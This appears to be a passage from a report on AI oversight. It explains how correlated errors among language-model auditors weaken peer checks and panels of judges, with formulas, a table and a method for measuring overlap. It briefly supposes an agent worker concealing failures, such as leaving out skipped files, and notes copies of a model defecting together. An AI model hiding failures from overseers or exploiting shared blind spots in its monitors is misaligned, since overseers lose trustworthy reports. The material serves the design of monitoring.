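Peer checks are weaker if the checker tends to miss what the worker missed. Copies of one model can behave very similarly. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once to build a game, 18 chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. In a repeated game where agents could cooperate or defect, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. Under mutual checking, workers may all stop working because the others have, and this risk is therefore more serious with copies than with people.

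Different models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it tended to overrate weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

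The effect on a second check is easy to calculate. If two auditors miss shares m₁ and m₂ of failures, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, both miss a share

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for pairs of models that judge the same claims. It estimates the correlations for 15 open-weight models, partly from their internal activity. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measures them for newer commercial models choosing the better of two responses. The table applies these correlations to two auditors that each miss 20% of failures. The last column gives the chance of failure above which a second reading of the log is worth 20,000 tokens.

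| Pair of auditors | ρ | Failures both miss | Second reading worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 4% | 25% |
| Different model families (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.26 | 8% | 34% |
| Same model family (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.36 | 10% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, average pair (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 13% | 57% |
| Identical misses | 1 | 20% | Never |

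At a 5% failure rate, a second full reading isn't worthwhile even if the auditors are independent, because the first auditor has already found most of the failures. If the auditors share errors, the second reading is even less useful.

The table also suggests that using a different model family helps only a little, and Gorbett and colleagues found the same. With one method of reading the models, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse. Each model's accuracy mattered about as much as the overlap, and a checker from another family may be less accurate. On average, the second model exposed only about two-fifths of the better model's errors.

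Other studies disagree about how much model families matter. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product data, found an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation hardly differed between leading models from the same company and those from different companies. Their three most accurate judges, from three companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time on one test but made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Leading models and small open ones shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the panel's independent information, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three best judges alone.

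Larger panels therefore give a supervisor less than their size suggests. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions that 100 people had also answered, and got a figure of 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The best single judge did as well as the panel or better. These questions were often ambiguous, and people disagreed about them too, so a panel may do better on whether a test ran.

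Improving the auditor seems to help more than adding auditors. Gorbett and colleagues tried to identify false claims among those that two models accepted. A detector that used both models' internal activity did no better than one that used only the better model's. A supervisor with enough tokens for one more check should probably use them on a stronger auditor or on running the code.

They also describe a test that needs no answer key. The supervisor asks the auditor, in separate calls, about two statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "The last test run came after the last edit" and "The last edit came after the last test run". An auditor that accepts both must be wrong about one. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, such contradictions accounted for 30% to 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their written answers, depending on the data. The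 test can't detect an auditor that confidently accepts the false statement and rejects the true one.

None of this research measured whether a copy of the worker overlooks the failures that the worker concealed. The answer may depend on why the worker concealed them. An error message in the log is as visible to a copy as to any other reader. But if the worker didn't mention skipping four files because it considered them unimportant, a copy may well agree.

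A developer can test whether a copy of the agent and a different model miss the same failures by planting known failures in 100 logs and having both review them. If each misses 20 and 13 of those are the same, the correlation between their errors is about 0.56. If only four are the same, their errors are roughly independent.
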